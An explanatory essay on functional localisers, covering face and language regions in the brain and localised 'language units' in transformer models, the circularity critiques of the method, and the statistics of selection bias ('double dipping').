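# Functional localisation and the circularity of identifying components by the function they perform

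## What it means to identify a component by its function

Functional localisation is the practice of finding a part of a brain, or of an artificial neural network, by what the part does. A researcher presents two kinds of input, measures how strongly each part of the system responds to each kind, and selects the parts that respond more to one than to the other. Neuroscientists have done this since the 1990s, and researchers have applied the same procedure to language models since about 2024. Critics repeatedly object that choosing a part for its function cannot count as evidence that the part has that function.

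The best-known example in neuroscience is a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and at common objects. In 12 of the 15, an area in the fusiform gyrus (a fold low in the temporal lobe) was significantly more active for faces than for objects. The researchers then marked out that area in each person separately and ran new tests inside it, where it also responded more to faces than to houses or hands.

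In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas to 18 language models. They presented each model with 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, ranked its units by how much more strongly each responded to the sentences, and treated the top of the ranking, usually the top 1%, as the model's "language network". In ten models, switching off those units lowered scores on language tests far more than switching off the same number of units at random.

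### Voxels, units, layers and heads

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method used in the face study, measures neural activity indirectly. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by some seconds, in a grid of small boxes called voxels. In *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) report scans with voxels two millimetres on each side. Even a voxel that small holds many thousands of neurons, so its response is an average across them. The voxels that a localiser picks out in one person's brain make up a functional region of interest.

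These language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates one after another. A unit is one position in that list, read after one layer. Llama 3 8B, one of the models AlKhamissi and colleagues use as an illustration, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units, and 1% of them is about 1,300. Units at the same position in different layers are related, because each layer adds its own contribution to the list it receives and passes on the sum. For example, the number in position 7 after layer 20 is the number in position 7 after layer 19 plus what layer 20 adds. Each layer also contains several attention heads, which carry information between tokens. A head computes which earlier tokens to draw on and what to take from them.

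"Component" here means anything from a cortical region to a single unit in an artificial neural network. Researchers can read a unit's value exactly, overwrite it or set it to zero (switching a component off to see what changes is called ablation). They can't do that to a voxel in a healthy volunteer, and most evidence about what people lose when a region is damaged comes from strokes and injuries.

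### Decomposition and localisation

Both studies follow an older approach to explanation. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two heuristics scientists use to take a complex system apart, and Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies them to neural networks. Decomposition divides what the system does into sub-functions and the system itself into physical or structural parts. Localisation assigns the sub-functions to the parts and commits the researcher to showing that something in the system performs each one. The goal is a mechanism, which Bechtel defines in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* as a system of distinguishable parts whose operations, suitably organised, generate the phenomenon of interest.

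These two heuristics are rules of thumb and can fail. They suit what the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable systems, whose parts behave almost independently in the short run and affect one another only slowly and in the aggregate. Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms, where each room quickly settles to its own temperature and the building as a whole evens out much later. Whether a brain is nearly decomposable is an empirical question. In the 1820s Pierre Flourens removed parts of pigeons' brains and found no special regions for perception or memory within the cerebrum, only deficits that grew with the amount of tissue he removed. Paul Broca's work on speech in 1861, and later studies of movement and vision, made it hard to reject localisation entirely.

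Even the successes needed correcting. In 1881 Hermann Munk used evidence from lesions to place basic visual processing in the occipital lobe. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in that region in the 1960s, the cells seemed to respond only to edges, and researchers later found responses to motion, colour and shape further forward. Munk had found a place that mattered for vision but described its function much too broadly. This seems to be the normal course of events, and it suggests treating a first localisation as a hypothesis about where to look.

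With a functional localiser, the researcher names the sub-function first and then uses the responses to select the part. This seems harmless for the face area, since its voxels mostly form a patch that one could identify on other grounds. The 1,300 units are a stranger case, because nobody had a reason to treat them as one thing before the test grouped them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the obvious structural pieces of a network, such as neurons and attention heads, often don't correspond to functional roles. They also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. If they are right, a set of units selected by a localiser is in principle no worse a candidate for a part than a neuron or a head, but whether it counts as one depends on what it helps to explain.

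### Three senses of "function"

Someone who says that a patch of cortex "has the function of processing faces" may mean only that it responds more to faces than to other things. This is the weakest sense of "function", and it refers to a component's response profile, or how strongly the component responds to each kind of input. A stronger claim is about the component's causal contribution, meaning what the system does worse or differently when the component is altered. An even stronger claim is about the component's computation, meaning what input it takes, how it transforms that input and what it passes on.

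Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, distinguishes a component's "workings", the low-level operations it performs, from its "uses", the capacities that depend on those operations. This distinction helps to separate computation from causal contribution. Bergeron's example is Broca's area, whose uses include speech production, the processing of musical and linguistic syntax, object manipulation and the sequencing of actions. Some researchers propose that its workings consist of putting many kinds of input in sequence, and others that they consist of detecting and extracting hierarchical structure. Either proposal would explain these uses, so the uses alone don't show which is correct.

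The same author had argued in a 2008 dissertation, *Cognitive architecture and the brain*, that researchers may need to describe a region's contribution by the type of operation it performs, without referring to a particular class of stimulus. On that view, "face area" could be a good label for a region's response profile but the wrong kind of label for its computation.

The response profile of the fusiform face area fits more than one account of its function. Researchers have long disputed whether the region is specialised for faces or serves expert recognition of any category whose members people learn to tell apart. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* recounts that supporters of the expertise view have linked expertise with cars, birds, chess and artificial objects called greebles to increased selectivity in the region.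 Selectivity is a stronger response to one class of input than to the classes a researcher compares it with. Both sides accept that the region responds more to faces than to ordinary objects.

Comparing the region's responses to faces and objects cannot show whether it encodes eyes, noses and mouths independently of their arrangement or together with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The Fusiform Face Area Is Engaged in Holistic, Not Parts-Based, Representation*. They compared patterns of activity across many voxels with people's success at telling face parts apart, with the normal arrangement of the face present or absent, and concluded that the region represents faces as wholes.

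### Three senses of "identify"

"Identify" is just as ambiguous. To identify a component can mean to find it, to define it, or to count it as the same component in another brain or model. A single passage by Marvi and colleagues uses all three senses. Each face area or language area lies in roughly the same place in nearly everyone, but the exact spot varies, so a researcher has to scan each new participant to find it. Marvi and colleagues also write of the contrast (the pair of conditions compared) "by which that region or set of regions is defined". They say that laboratories can refer to the same region in different people because the same contrast picks it out.

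In the same study, Marvi and colleagues treat a contrast as a way to find a region rather than as its strict definition. The study introduced a faster localiser that finds 14 regions in 14 minutes, and for some regions the new test uses a different contrast from the standard one. For the right temporo-parietal junction, a region near the back of the brain that researchers associate with thinking about other people's minds, the standard test compares stories about emotional pain with stories about physical pain. The new test compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. If the contrast strictly defined the region, two contrasts would define two regions, and it would make no sense to ask whether the new test had found the right one. Marvi and colleagues do ask this, and they report that the fast localiser finds similar regions with similar response profiles.

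In practice, then, researchers who use localisers treat the contrast as a fallible detector. *How do functional localizers work?*, from the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, allows that researchers may have to abandon some of the lab's current language regions, split others and merge still others as they learn more. This is hard to square with the idea that the regions are simply whatever the localiser returns.

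In brains, rough location offers a partial check on whether two components are the same, since a "face area" in one participant's frontal lobe would raise questions. Separately trained language models have no shared map. Position 7 in one model has no particular relation to position 7 in another, and only depth in the stack of layers offers a loose counterpart to location. AlKhamissi and colleagues reasonably count comparability across models among the advantages of their method. But when they say that two models both have a language network, the networks are the same only in that they pass the same localiser and behave alike in further tests, so the claim of sameness is only as good as those tests.

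### The ladder of claims

Much of the argument about localisation goes wrong because people offer evidence for one claim and draw conclusions about a stronger one. For the language units, the claims are:

1. These units respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words.
2. Removing these units harms the model's language.
3. These units perform a stated computation by stated steps.

They correspond to response profile, causal contribution and computation performed.

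A unit's response shows that information about the input reaches it, but not that anything later in the model uses that information. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two other localisers from neuroscience on ten models, one for demanding reasoning and one for thinking about other minds. Both localisers identified a top 1% of units in every model, because any ranking has a top 1%. Removing those units caused the expected harm, beyond that of removing random units, in only three models for reasoning and four for social inference. In the other models, the units responded but showed no such causal role, at least on the single benchmark used for each ability.

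Inferring what a component computes from the harm its removal causes is harder still. Unplugging a radio silences it, but the power cable plays no part in tuning. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises a similar objection to the language network: the localiser may have picked up outlier neurons, units with extreme values whose loss upsets a model generally, in which case the damage is weak evidence about language. The comparison with random units rules out the idea that removing any 1% of units would do as much harm. It does not rule out the outlier explanation, because the random units were all drawn from those the localiser had passed over and so included none of the units under suspicion. AlKhamissi and colleagues also concede that a model without its language units cannot do any task posed in words, because it can no longer interpret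 the input. On this evidence, it looks safe to conclude that removing the units harms language but much less safe to conclude that it harms language *in particular*, and neither conclusion would establish what the units compute.

A claim higher on the ladder does not guarantee the claims below it, either. A component could perform exactly the computation a researcher ascribes to it, yet removing it would do no harm if a second component could do the same job. The ladder therefore ranks claims by how much of a mechanism they describe, and each claim needs its own evidence.

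### Three forms of circularity

The general worry is that a researcher chooses a component because it shows a certain function, then cites it as evidence that the system has a part with that function. The way the researcher chose the component already guaranteed that result.

Critics have at least three different faults in mind when they call functional localisation circular. An analysis is circular by selection when it measures a component's effect with the same data used to choose the component. For example, a researcher might pick the units that responded most to 240 sentences, then report the size of their response to those same sentences, which includes the chance fluctuations that helped get them picked. A claim is circular by definition when it follows from how the researcher defined the component. If "face area" means whatever tissue responds more to faces than to objects, then the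 finding that the face area responds more to faces than to objects is true by definition. A method is circular by presupposition when it yields its conclusion only for someone who already accepts the theory under test. For example, a researcher might compare brain responses to stories that require reasoning about beliefs with responses to stories that do not, and report the difference as the brain's component for such reasoning, having assumed that a single such component exists.

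Circularity by selection and circularity by definition need different remedies. Testing on new data addresses circularity by selection, so AlKhamissi and colleagues used new sentences and non-words to measure how their chosen units respond. Circularity by definition remains even with new data if they come from the same contrast. Addressing it requires a result that the contrast did not guarantee, such as the weaker response to houses and hands that Kanwisher and colleagues found.

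Presupposition is the hardest of the three to remove. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a localiser as a contrast between stimuli that require a capacity and closely matched stimuli that do not. It also acknowledges that theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what others think, may not be a single thing, and adds that quite different tests, such as economic games and stories about moral intent, activate the same region in people. That agreement is some evidence that the region is more than an artefact of one set of stories. But researchers chose these tests because they already regarded them as tests of theory of mind, so the agreement cannot by itself show that theory of mind is the right name for what the tests share.

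## How functional localisers work in the brain, and the dispute over them

### Finding the face area

In a localiser for the fusiform face area, the participant looks at pictures of faces and pictures of assorted common objects, in blocks of one kind at a time. Blocks help because the signal adds up over successive pictures. EvLab says that a block typically lasts 16 to 24 seconds and that 10 to 12 blocks per condition are generally enough, so two conditions take between five and ten minutes of scanning.

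For every voxel, the researcher compares the signal during face blocks with the signal during object blocks, and keeps the voxels where the difference passes a statistical threshold. The resulting map of one person's brain often has several clusters. The researcher picks the one in the fusiform gyrus, so the choice depends on anatomy as well as on the response. The same person then sees new kinds of picture, and the researcher averages the response over all the voxels in that cluster. Kanwisher and colleagues reported data from only five people in the first of these follow-up tests.

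The region that a face localiser identifies depends on the comparison pictures. McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, showed people faces mixed in with non-object images, and the posterior fusiform gyrus became active in both hemispheres. When they mixed the faces in with objects instead, only a small region on the right became active. Flowers also activated both sides when they appeared among non-objects, but neither side when they appeared among objects. So a lot of fusiform cortex responds to faces without responding specially to them, and comparing faces with objects excludes that part.

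Subtracting the response to comparison pictures from the response to faces may remove too much. *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing* notes that about half the participants in the 1997 face study showed the face area only on the right. *Properties of face localizer activations and their application in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) fingerprinting* reports the same asymmetry when the comparison pictures are mixed objects, but a face area on both sides when they are houses or landscapes. One possible reason is that a block of spoons, hats and irons varies more in shape and use than a block of faces, and this variety may itself increase the response to the objects. If so, a person who seems to have no left face area may show one when faces are compared with different pictures.

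Twenty years later, Kanwisher wrote in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led* (2017) that the paper's impact came less from its particular findings than from the method it promoted and the picture of the mind that the method led to.

### Why each brain needs its own map

Functional areas fall at different coordinates in different people, even after researchers stretch each person's scan to fit a template brain. This is a problem for the obvious alternative to using a localiser, which is to average the signal at each coordinate across people. *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) uses the primary visual cortex as an example. This area lies along the same fold at the back of every brain, but a map built from the post-mortem tissue of ten brains shows it in different positions on the template. Aligning brains by their folds lines up the early visual areas better but does little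 for the category-selective regions in the temporal lobe.

Drawing a region at the same coordinates in every brain can understate how selective the tissue is. Suppose a patch of cortex has a response strength of 2.0 to faces and 0.5 to objects, while the tissue around it has a strength of 1.0 to both. The patch's position varies slightly from person to person, so in each brain the region covers half patch and half surrounding tissue. Its average response is then 1.5 to faces and 0.75 to objects. The region responds twice as strongly to faces as to objects, although the patch responds four times as strongly and the surrounding tissue shows no preference, so no tissue in anyone's brain has the twofold preference the average shows.

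Saxe and colleagues show this with real data. A face area defined from the group's averaged data responded less to faces than areas defined person by person, and tended to respond more to everything else. The area can even vanish: EvLab's *What are the advantages of functional localizers over traditional group-averaging methods?* says that it often fails to appear in group analyses although every individual has one. ("Every individual" is stronger than the 12 out of 15 in the 1997 study, but *Explicating the Face Perception Network with White Matter Connectivity* did find a face-selective cluster in the expected part of the fusiform gyrus, in both hemispheres of all its participants.)

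Part of this advantage is expected, because picking the voxels with the largest preference for faces in each person should yield a larger preference than picking by coordinates, provided the preference is stable. A comparison is more informative if it uses a condition that played no part in the selection. EvLab's *What advantages does this method have for me for analyzing my own data?* describes a case in which researchers selected each person's language-responsive voxels and found that they did not respond at all to a spatial working memory task. The selection contrasted sentences with nonwords, so it could not have guaranteed this result. Regions drawn from group data had responded weakly to both language and the spatial task, which would have suggested that the two abilities share tissue.

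### The language localiser

Language was harder to localise than face processing, because the active tissue is spread over much of the left hemisphere and often has no obvious borders between regions. It is also hard to tell which part of one person's map corresponds to which part of another's. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) developed a procedure for these problems in a study of 37 native English speakers.

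They contrasted sentences, such as "the dog chased the cat all day long", with strings of pronounceable nonwords, such as "cron dactor did mamp fambed blalk the malvite". They built the nonwords by recombining the syllables of real words, so that the two conditions would match in length and sound. The sentences add the meaning of words and the way words combine. Broader contrasts, such as reading a text versus staring at a cross, produce more robust activation but probably also pick up regions unrelated to language.

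Twelve people simply read the material. Sentences are more interesting than nonwords, though, so the difference might have reflected attention. A second group of 13 therefore had to say after each string whether a particular word or nonword had been in it, a task that is harder with nonwords and should push attention the other way. The maps looked similar. To turn those maps into regions, Fedorenko and colleagues then went through four steps:

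1. They laid the maps of these 25 people on top of one another and counted, for each voxel, how many people showed a significant preference for sentences there. The best score anywhere in the brain was 18 out of 25, and only two voxels reached it.
2. An algorithm divided this map of counts into areas, starting from each local peak and growing outwards until it met the area growing from the next peak. This produced 180 areas.
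3. They kept the 16 areas in which at least 20 of the 25 people had at least one significant voxel.
4. Within each of these areas, they took each person's own significant voxels as that person's region.

The 16 areas therefore only mark where to search, and researchers use each person's own data to define the region. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, the average person's region filled about 15% of the search area.

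Fedorenko and colleagues then required each region to respond more to sentences than to nonwords in a scanning run they had not used to define it, and more to sentences than to a blank baseline. The stronger response to sentences also had to appear in 12 new participants, both when they read and when they listened. Thirteen of the 16 regions qualified, three of them with a marginal result on one test. The listening test is the most informative, since a region that responded only to the look of familiar words would have failed it.

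They also measured how consistent the pattern of voxels in each search area was. The average correlation was 0.52 between the two halves of a person's data and 0.10 between different people's data. The layout is thus fairly stable within a person and close to unrelated across people, which strongly supports localising regions in each person individually.

### What the two sides disagreed about in 2006

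Four years before the language study, a single issue of the journal *NeuroImage* carried a dispute over localisers. Karl Friston and four colleagues concluded in *A critique of functional localisers* that localiser scans can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of functional anatomy. Saxe and colleagues replied, and Friston and Henson (2006) answered them in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*. Several of the best-known objections appear in this last piece, so Saxe and colleagues could not respond to them in the exchange, although parts of their reply are relevant.

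The dispute arose partly from professional irritation with reviewers, who had begun to insist on localisers. One reviewer asked why a study of the fusiform region had not used a separate localiser for the face area. Saxe and colleagues remarked that the critique left this question unanswered. Friston and Henson replied that the researchers had not been interested in the face area.

The disagreement was narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both sides accepted that the same function can be located in different places in different people's brains, and Friston and Henson had no objection to analysing people one at a time. They objected to running the localiser as a separate session, when researchers could build the same comparison into the main experiment as one factor among several, and to averaging over every voxel the localiser picks out. They preferred to use the localising contrast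 to narrow down where to look, then test individual voxels there.

### Functionally selective voxels

Friston and Henson object that functional regions of interest address only "the functional selectivity of functionally selective voxels". They call this a tautology and say it rules out any question about how function relates to brain structure.

Saxe and colleagues had opened their paper with a comparison that answers at least half of this objection. The Gulf Stream, a warm current in the Atlantic, leaves the American coast near Cape Hatteras, but the spot can shift by as much as a hundred kilometres. An oceanographer who wants to study its water therefore cannot rely on latitude and longitude to find it. She first locates the current by measuring temperature or looking at satellite photographs, and then studies the water there. Finding the current by its warmth does not make everything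 she learns about it true by definition.

One example is Epstein and Kanwisher's study of the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds more to scenes than to faces or single objects. The scenes included furnished rooms, so the localiser could not show whether the region was responding to the furniture or to the layout of the space. To find out, the researchers showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture alone, rearranged at random. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones. The contrast used to identify the region did not guarantee this result, which could easily have been different.

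The charge of tautology therefore holds only against studies that stop at the localiser without testing anything new. The complaint about structure still stands. If a researcher averages the response over all the voxels that pass the test and reports one number, the reader learns what the region responds to but little about how the response is distributed within it.

The Gulf Stream comparison also makes the method look a little stronger than it is. Warmth is only a sign of the current, and an oceanographer can check it against the movement of the water. A researcher who finds a region by its response needs a similar second check, but Saxe and colleagues admit that most of the cortex had no clear anatomical or connectivity marker to provide one. For language, at least, the evidence has improved. EvLab reports that a network much like the one its localiser finds also emerges from scans of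 people at rest, when researchers group regions by how closely their activity rises and falls together. Those scans involve no sentences or nonwords, so the agreement is evidence that the contrast has found something real.

### The rest of the brain

A stronger response to one condition than another does not, on its own, show that a region is special. The effect might be present across the whole brain, be the edge of a much larger response nearby, or come from another region that sends signals back to this one. Friston and colleagues objected that researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities by measuring a single region of interest. Saxe and colleagues agreed, and proposed measuring several regions or analysing the whole brain alongside the region of interest.

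They illustrated it with an experiment on the extrastriate body area, a region towards the side and back of the brain that responds more to bodies than to objects. Localisers find one of its close neighbours, MT, by its response to motion, and the other, LO, by its response to objects as opposed to textures. All three regions respond robustly to still photographs of bodies, so a study that measured only the body area's response to such photographs could have badly misled its readers. Saxe and two other colleagues showed people photographs of body parts from two viewpoints, as one sees one's own body and as one sees somebody else's. The body area in the right hemisphere responded slightly more to the view of somebody else's body. Its two neighbours did not, and a statistical test confirmed that their response profiles differed from that of the body area.

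A group in Wales had found the same effect with different pictures and a different scanner. One group averaged all of the region's voxels, while the other averaged only those in a small cube around the peak. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one laboratory's procedure.

The experiment rules out a brain-wide effect and spillover from those two neighbouring regions. It doesn't rule out the same effect in an unmeasured region, or show that the body area produces the effect rather than receiving it from elsewhere. Friston and Henson would add that measuring more regions only partly substitutes for a whole-brain analysis, which they regard as equivalent to performing every possible region-of-interest analysis at once.

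In principle they are right, but a whole-brain analysis makes real effects harder to detect because it tests so many voxels. With 20,000 voxels and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 1,000 false positives, so the researcher has to correct for the number of tests by requiring much stronger evidence from each voxel. In the body-area experiment, a whole-brain analysis of the 12 participants missed the effect of viewpoint altogether. Saxe and colleagues also cite a database in which 49% of 1,705 imaging articles that reported significance values for brain locations gave only uncorrected ones, which suggests that many researchers were not making this correction.

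Friston and Henson called the claim that localisers increase statistical power "nonsense", because power depends on how much of the brain is searched, and a researcher can also restrict a voxel-by-voxel search to a small area. This seems correct, but they suggest restricting the search to the localised region, which still requires a localiser. Power increases because the researcher knows where to look before testing, and a localiser is one way to find that out.

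This is the objection whose substance Saxe and colleagues accept. A researcher can use a single localised region to support a claim about that region, but has to examine the rest of the brain to claim that the response is absent elsewhere.

### Averages, and people who differ

Averaging across a region's voxels can also mislead. If half the voxels respond only to music and the other half only to speech, the average suggests that the region responds moderately to both, although no single voxel does. Friston and Henson point out that the average is an unbiased estimate of the response only if the region is homogeneous.

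Saxe and colleagues reply that researchers should test whether a region is homogeneous, and that all fMRI studies average anyway, since even a single voxel averages over many neurons. They cite work showing that the pattern of activity across voxels in the face area distinguished faces from other things but did not distinguish one kind of object from another, such as bottles from shoes. The researchers looked for one kind of hidden structure and did not find it. Fedorenko and colleagues are franker about the general problem. They say that a region that responds equally to two conditions may serve both, contain two separate parts, or contain two finely interleaved populations, and that researchers cannot tell which from a localiser alone. The advice to test for homogeneity is therefore sound, but how well it works depends on whether researchers follow it.

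A related objection is that functional localisers can hide differences between people. Friston and Henson imagine that some people use one region for a task while others use an anatomically distinct one. A researcher who defines the region by its response in each person would treat the two as the same region and average their responses without noticing the difference.

The face localiser has some protection against this, because a cluster in the wrong gyrus doesn't count as the fusiform face area. The search areas in the language localiser provide the same kind of protection. But this protection works by excluding unusual cases, and in the language study it seems to exclude a great deal. Of the 180 areas in the overlap map, Fedorenko and colleagues set aside 164, most of them small and specific to one person or a few people. The 16 they kept captured on average only half of each person's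 sentence-selective tissue. Noise is unlikely to account for the other half, since they set the threshold so that only about 5% of the significant voxels should be false positives. Some of the missed tissue lay in areas that a fair number of people shared, since lowering the cutoff from 80% of participants to 60% would have raised the proportion captured to 64%.

If different people processed language with different machinery, it would be hard to discover this with the method, and Friston and Henson's objection seems to hold on this point. None of this shows that people do differ in this way. Looking at each person's whole map as well partly answers the objection. EvLab says it always does this, partly to detect activity outside its regions.

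Friston and Henson also object that a separate localiser assumes a region's selectivity is the same in every task. Saxe and colleagues cite evidence that localised regions keep their position and selectivity from one scanning session to the next, but this shows stability over time rather than across tasks. The language localiser gave similar maps under passive reading and a memory task, which is more relevant to the objection, but that comparison covers only two tasks.

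### Landmarks, units and names

The last major objection concerns the effects of naming a region. Friston and Henson say that someone outside the field will probably tell you that a part of the brain called the fusiform face area (FFA) processes faces. Yet the standard contrast between faces and objects also identifies regions in the occipital and superior temporal cortex. Friston and Henson suspect that the fusiform region became famous partly by accident, because many early studies placed a detector over the back of the head that was less sensitive to regions further forward.

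Saxe and colleagues had tried to head this off by distinguishing two uses of a localised region. A researcher can use it as a *landmark*, to reliably find the same place in different brains, whether they want to study the region itself or only something near it. This doesn't commit them to any view of what the region does. A researcher can also propose that the region is a *theoretical unit*, a component of the mind that performs some coherent operation. That further claim can be false even if the region turns up reliably in everyone.

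Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that not every region a localiser finds is a functional unit. Localisers dependably find certain frontal and parietal regions, but these respond during so many different tasks that the researchers who studied them argued against treating them as units. Saxe and colleagues think a few other regions do qualify, including the motion area, the face area and a region at the temporo-parietal junction that responds when people think about others' beliefs.

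They make a similar case for names. A name is "a tool, not a conclusion", and it can be useful without exact borders, just as the name Mount Fuji is useful even though nobody can say precisely where the mountain ends. They admit that names can do harm, citing bird brain anatomy, where misleading names caused so much confusion that researchers eventually held conferences to sort them out.

The distinction between landmarks and units answers the objection logically, since using a localiser does not commit anybody to believing in a "face module". The objection has more force as a point about how scientists behave. The full title of the 1997 paper already described the face area as a module specialised for face perception, so the name and the theory were introduced together. *Explicating the Face Perception Network with White Matter Connectivity* reports up to six face-selective regions in each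 hemisphere and notes that researchers commonly report and consider only three in that part of the brain. Some of the narrowing that Friston and Henson complained of had evidently happened.

### Whether the method disappeared

Friston and Henson suspected that functional regions of interest would fall out of use because the questions researchers use them to address are too limited. They thought that high-resolution imaging and the analysis of fine-grained patterns across voxels were already undermining the approach.

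This prediction was wrong. A decade later, Scott et al. (2016) described functional localisers as long established in vision research and since extended to speech, voices and higher-level language. Laboratories were still developing them in 2025, when Marvi and colleagues presented a faster version. By then the method had also spread to language models, and *On Emergent Social World Models* adopted it in 2026.

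Researchers who use localisers have adopted a fair amount of what the critics recommended, and the method's survival doesn't show that the critics were wrong about its limits. Analysing patterns across voxels was supposed to replace regions of interest, but researchers now do it within those regions, as Zhang and colleagues did to test whether the face area represents faces as wholes. Fedorenko and colleagues recommend whole-brain analyses as a supplement. A test that finds 14 regions in one session also makes it easy to run the kind of comparison that the body-area experiment made with three, although it still leaves out activity in the rest of the brain.

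## Choosing and testing components on the same data

When Fedorenko and colleagues built their language localiser, they required each region to prefer sentences to nonwords in a scanning run they had not used to define that region. This guards against circularity by selection. The fault is purely statistical, so researchers can calculate its size in simple cases.

### Where the bias comes from

A measured response is the true response plus noise. A researcher who keeps the components with the highest measurements keeps some because their true response is high and others because their noise happened to be high. The noise averages to zero across all the components but is positive on average among the chosen ones, so their measured average overstates their true average. A second, independent measurement of the chosen components gives an unbiased estimate of their true average, because its noise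 had no influence on the choice.

Suppose a language model the size of Llama 3 8B has 131,072 units, none of which distinguishes sentences from non-words. A researcher presents both kinds of text and computes a t-statistic for each unit, which is the difference between its average responses to the two kinds divided by the amount that difference would typically vary by chance. If the noise is independent across units, the t-statistics roughly follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researcher keeps the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics, about 1,300 of them.

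The top 1% of a normal curve begins at 2.33. The average of the values beyond that cutoff is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the proportion beyond it, which is 0.0267 / 0.01, or about 2.67. The 1,300 units therefore have an average t of about 2.67 even though none of them is selective. Most journals would accept a t of that size as significant evidence of selectivity if it came from a single unit picked in advance.

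The apparent size of this effect depends on the number of stimuli. With n stimuli per condition, a t-statistic of t corresponds to a difference of t × √(2/n) standard deviations. For 240 sentences and 240 non-word strings, a t-statistic of 2.67 corresponds to a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small. With 10 of each, the difference is about 1.2, which they would call very large. (The exact figure is nearer 1.35, because the normal approximation is slightly off for samples that small.) On fresh stimuli, the expected difference is zero in both cases.

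A rule that keeps the top 1% of units always selects some, so their selection is not evidence of a real effect. With a fixed threshold of about t = 5, which limits the chance of even one false positive among 131,072 units to 5%, pure noise would usually yield no units.

Real models presumably have some selective units, in which case only part of the apparent effect is noise. Suppose the true differences have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 across units. The share of the apparent effect that remains on fresh stimuli is the variance of the true differences divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance, which is 2/n for n stimuli per condition. This share is 83% with 240 stimuli per condition and 17% with 10.

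| Stimuli per condition | No true selectivity: same data | No true selectivity: fresh data | Some true selectivity: same data | Some true selectivity: fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.22 |

When there is some true selectivity, the selected units' measured selectivity is more than twice as high in the small experiment as in the large one, but their true selectivity is less than half as high.

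The same sentence run through the same language model normally gives the same numbers, so the noise comes from which sentences the researcher happened to use. Testing on fresh data therefore requires new sentences, not another run of the same 240. The noise in different units is also not independent, because every unit processes the same sentences and each layer adds to the list it receives. The figures in the table give a sense of the size of the problem, but the inflation in an actual model could be smaller or larger.

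### Double dipping in brain scans

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues named the practice "double dipping" and showed how it affects ordinary imaging analyses.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues' first demonstration started with real scans. People looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether the pattern of activity in the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, reflected the object's category and the person's task. They used all the scanning runs to select every voxel there that distinguished any two conditions at p < 0.001. Then they split the data in what looks like the proper way. They used the odd-numbered runs to get a typical pattern for each condition, and a simple program labelled each pattern from the even-numbered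 runs according to which typical pattern it resembled more.

The program identified both the category and the task more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75%, still significantly above chance. The first analysis had therefore exaggerated the category result and produced an entirely spurious task result, and the two had looked equally convincing.

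Splitting the data into odd and even runs after selecting the voxels didn't help, because the selection had already favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree between the two halves.

The second demonstration is closer to a functional localiser. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a small brain of 18,000 voxels, in which a block of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located the block by comparing A with D, with a strict correction for the number of voxels tested, and the localiser found the right place. They then used the same data to compare the region's responses to A and B. In 20 of 100 simulations, the test reported a stronger response to A at the 5% level, four times the rate expected when the true difference is zero.

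The bias arose at the edges of the region, where a few voxels were included because their noise during condition A happened to be high, and a few others were excluded because it happened to be low. The same thing happens when a researcher finds the face area by comparing faces (A) with objects (D), then reports from the same scans that it responds more to faces than to houses (B). Even if the location is right and the statistics are strict, the response profile will overstate the area's selectivity for faces.

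To see how common circular analyses were, Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined every fMRI paper published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis of data selected by a criterion that was not independent of the result. Another 20 described their methods too vaguely to tell. The researchers did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since one biased analysis may have little to do with a paper's main claim and the bias may be small.

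The bias can arise from grouping data as well as from picking a region. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* gives the example of a researcher who finds that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, then divides the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The neurons that started low now appear to become more active. Many of them were low only by chance on the first measurement, so we would expect them to rise on the second even if the treatment did nothing.

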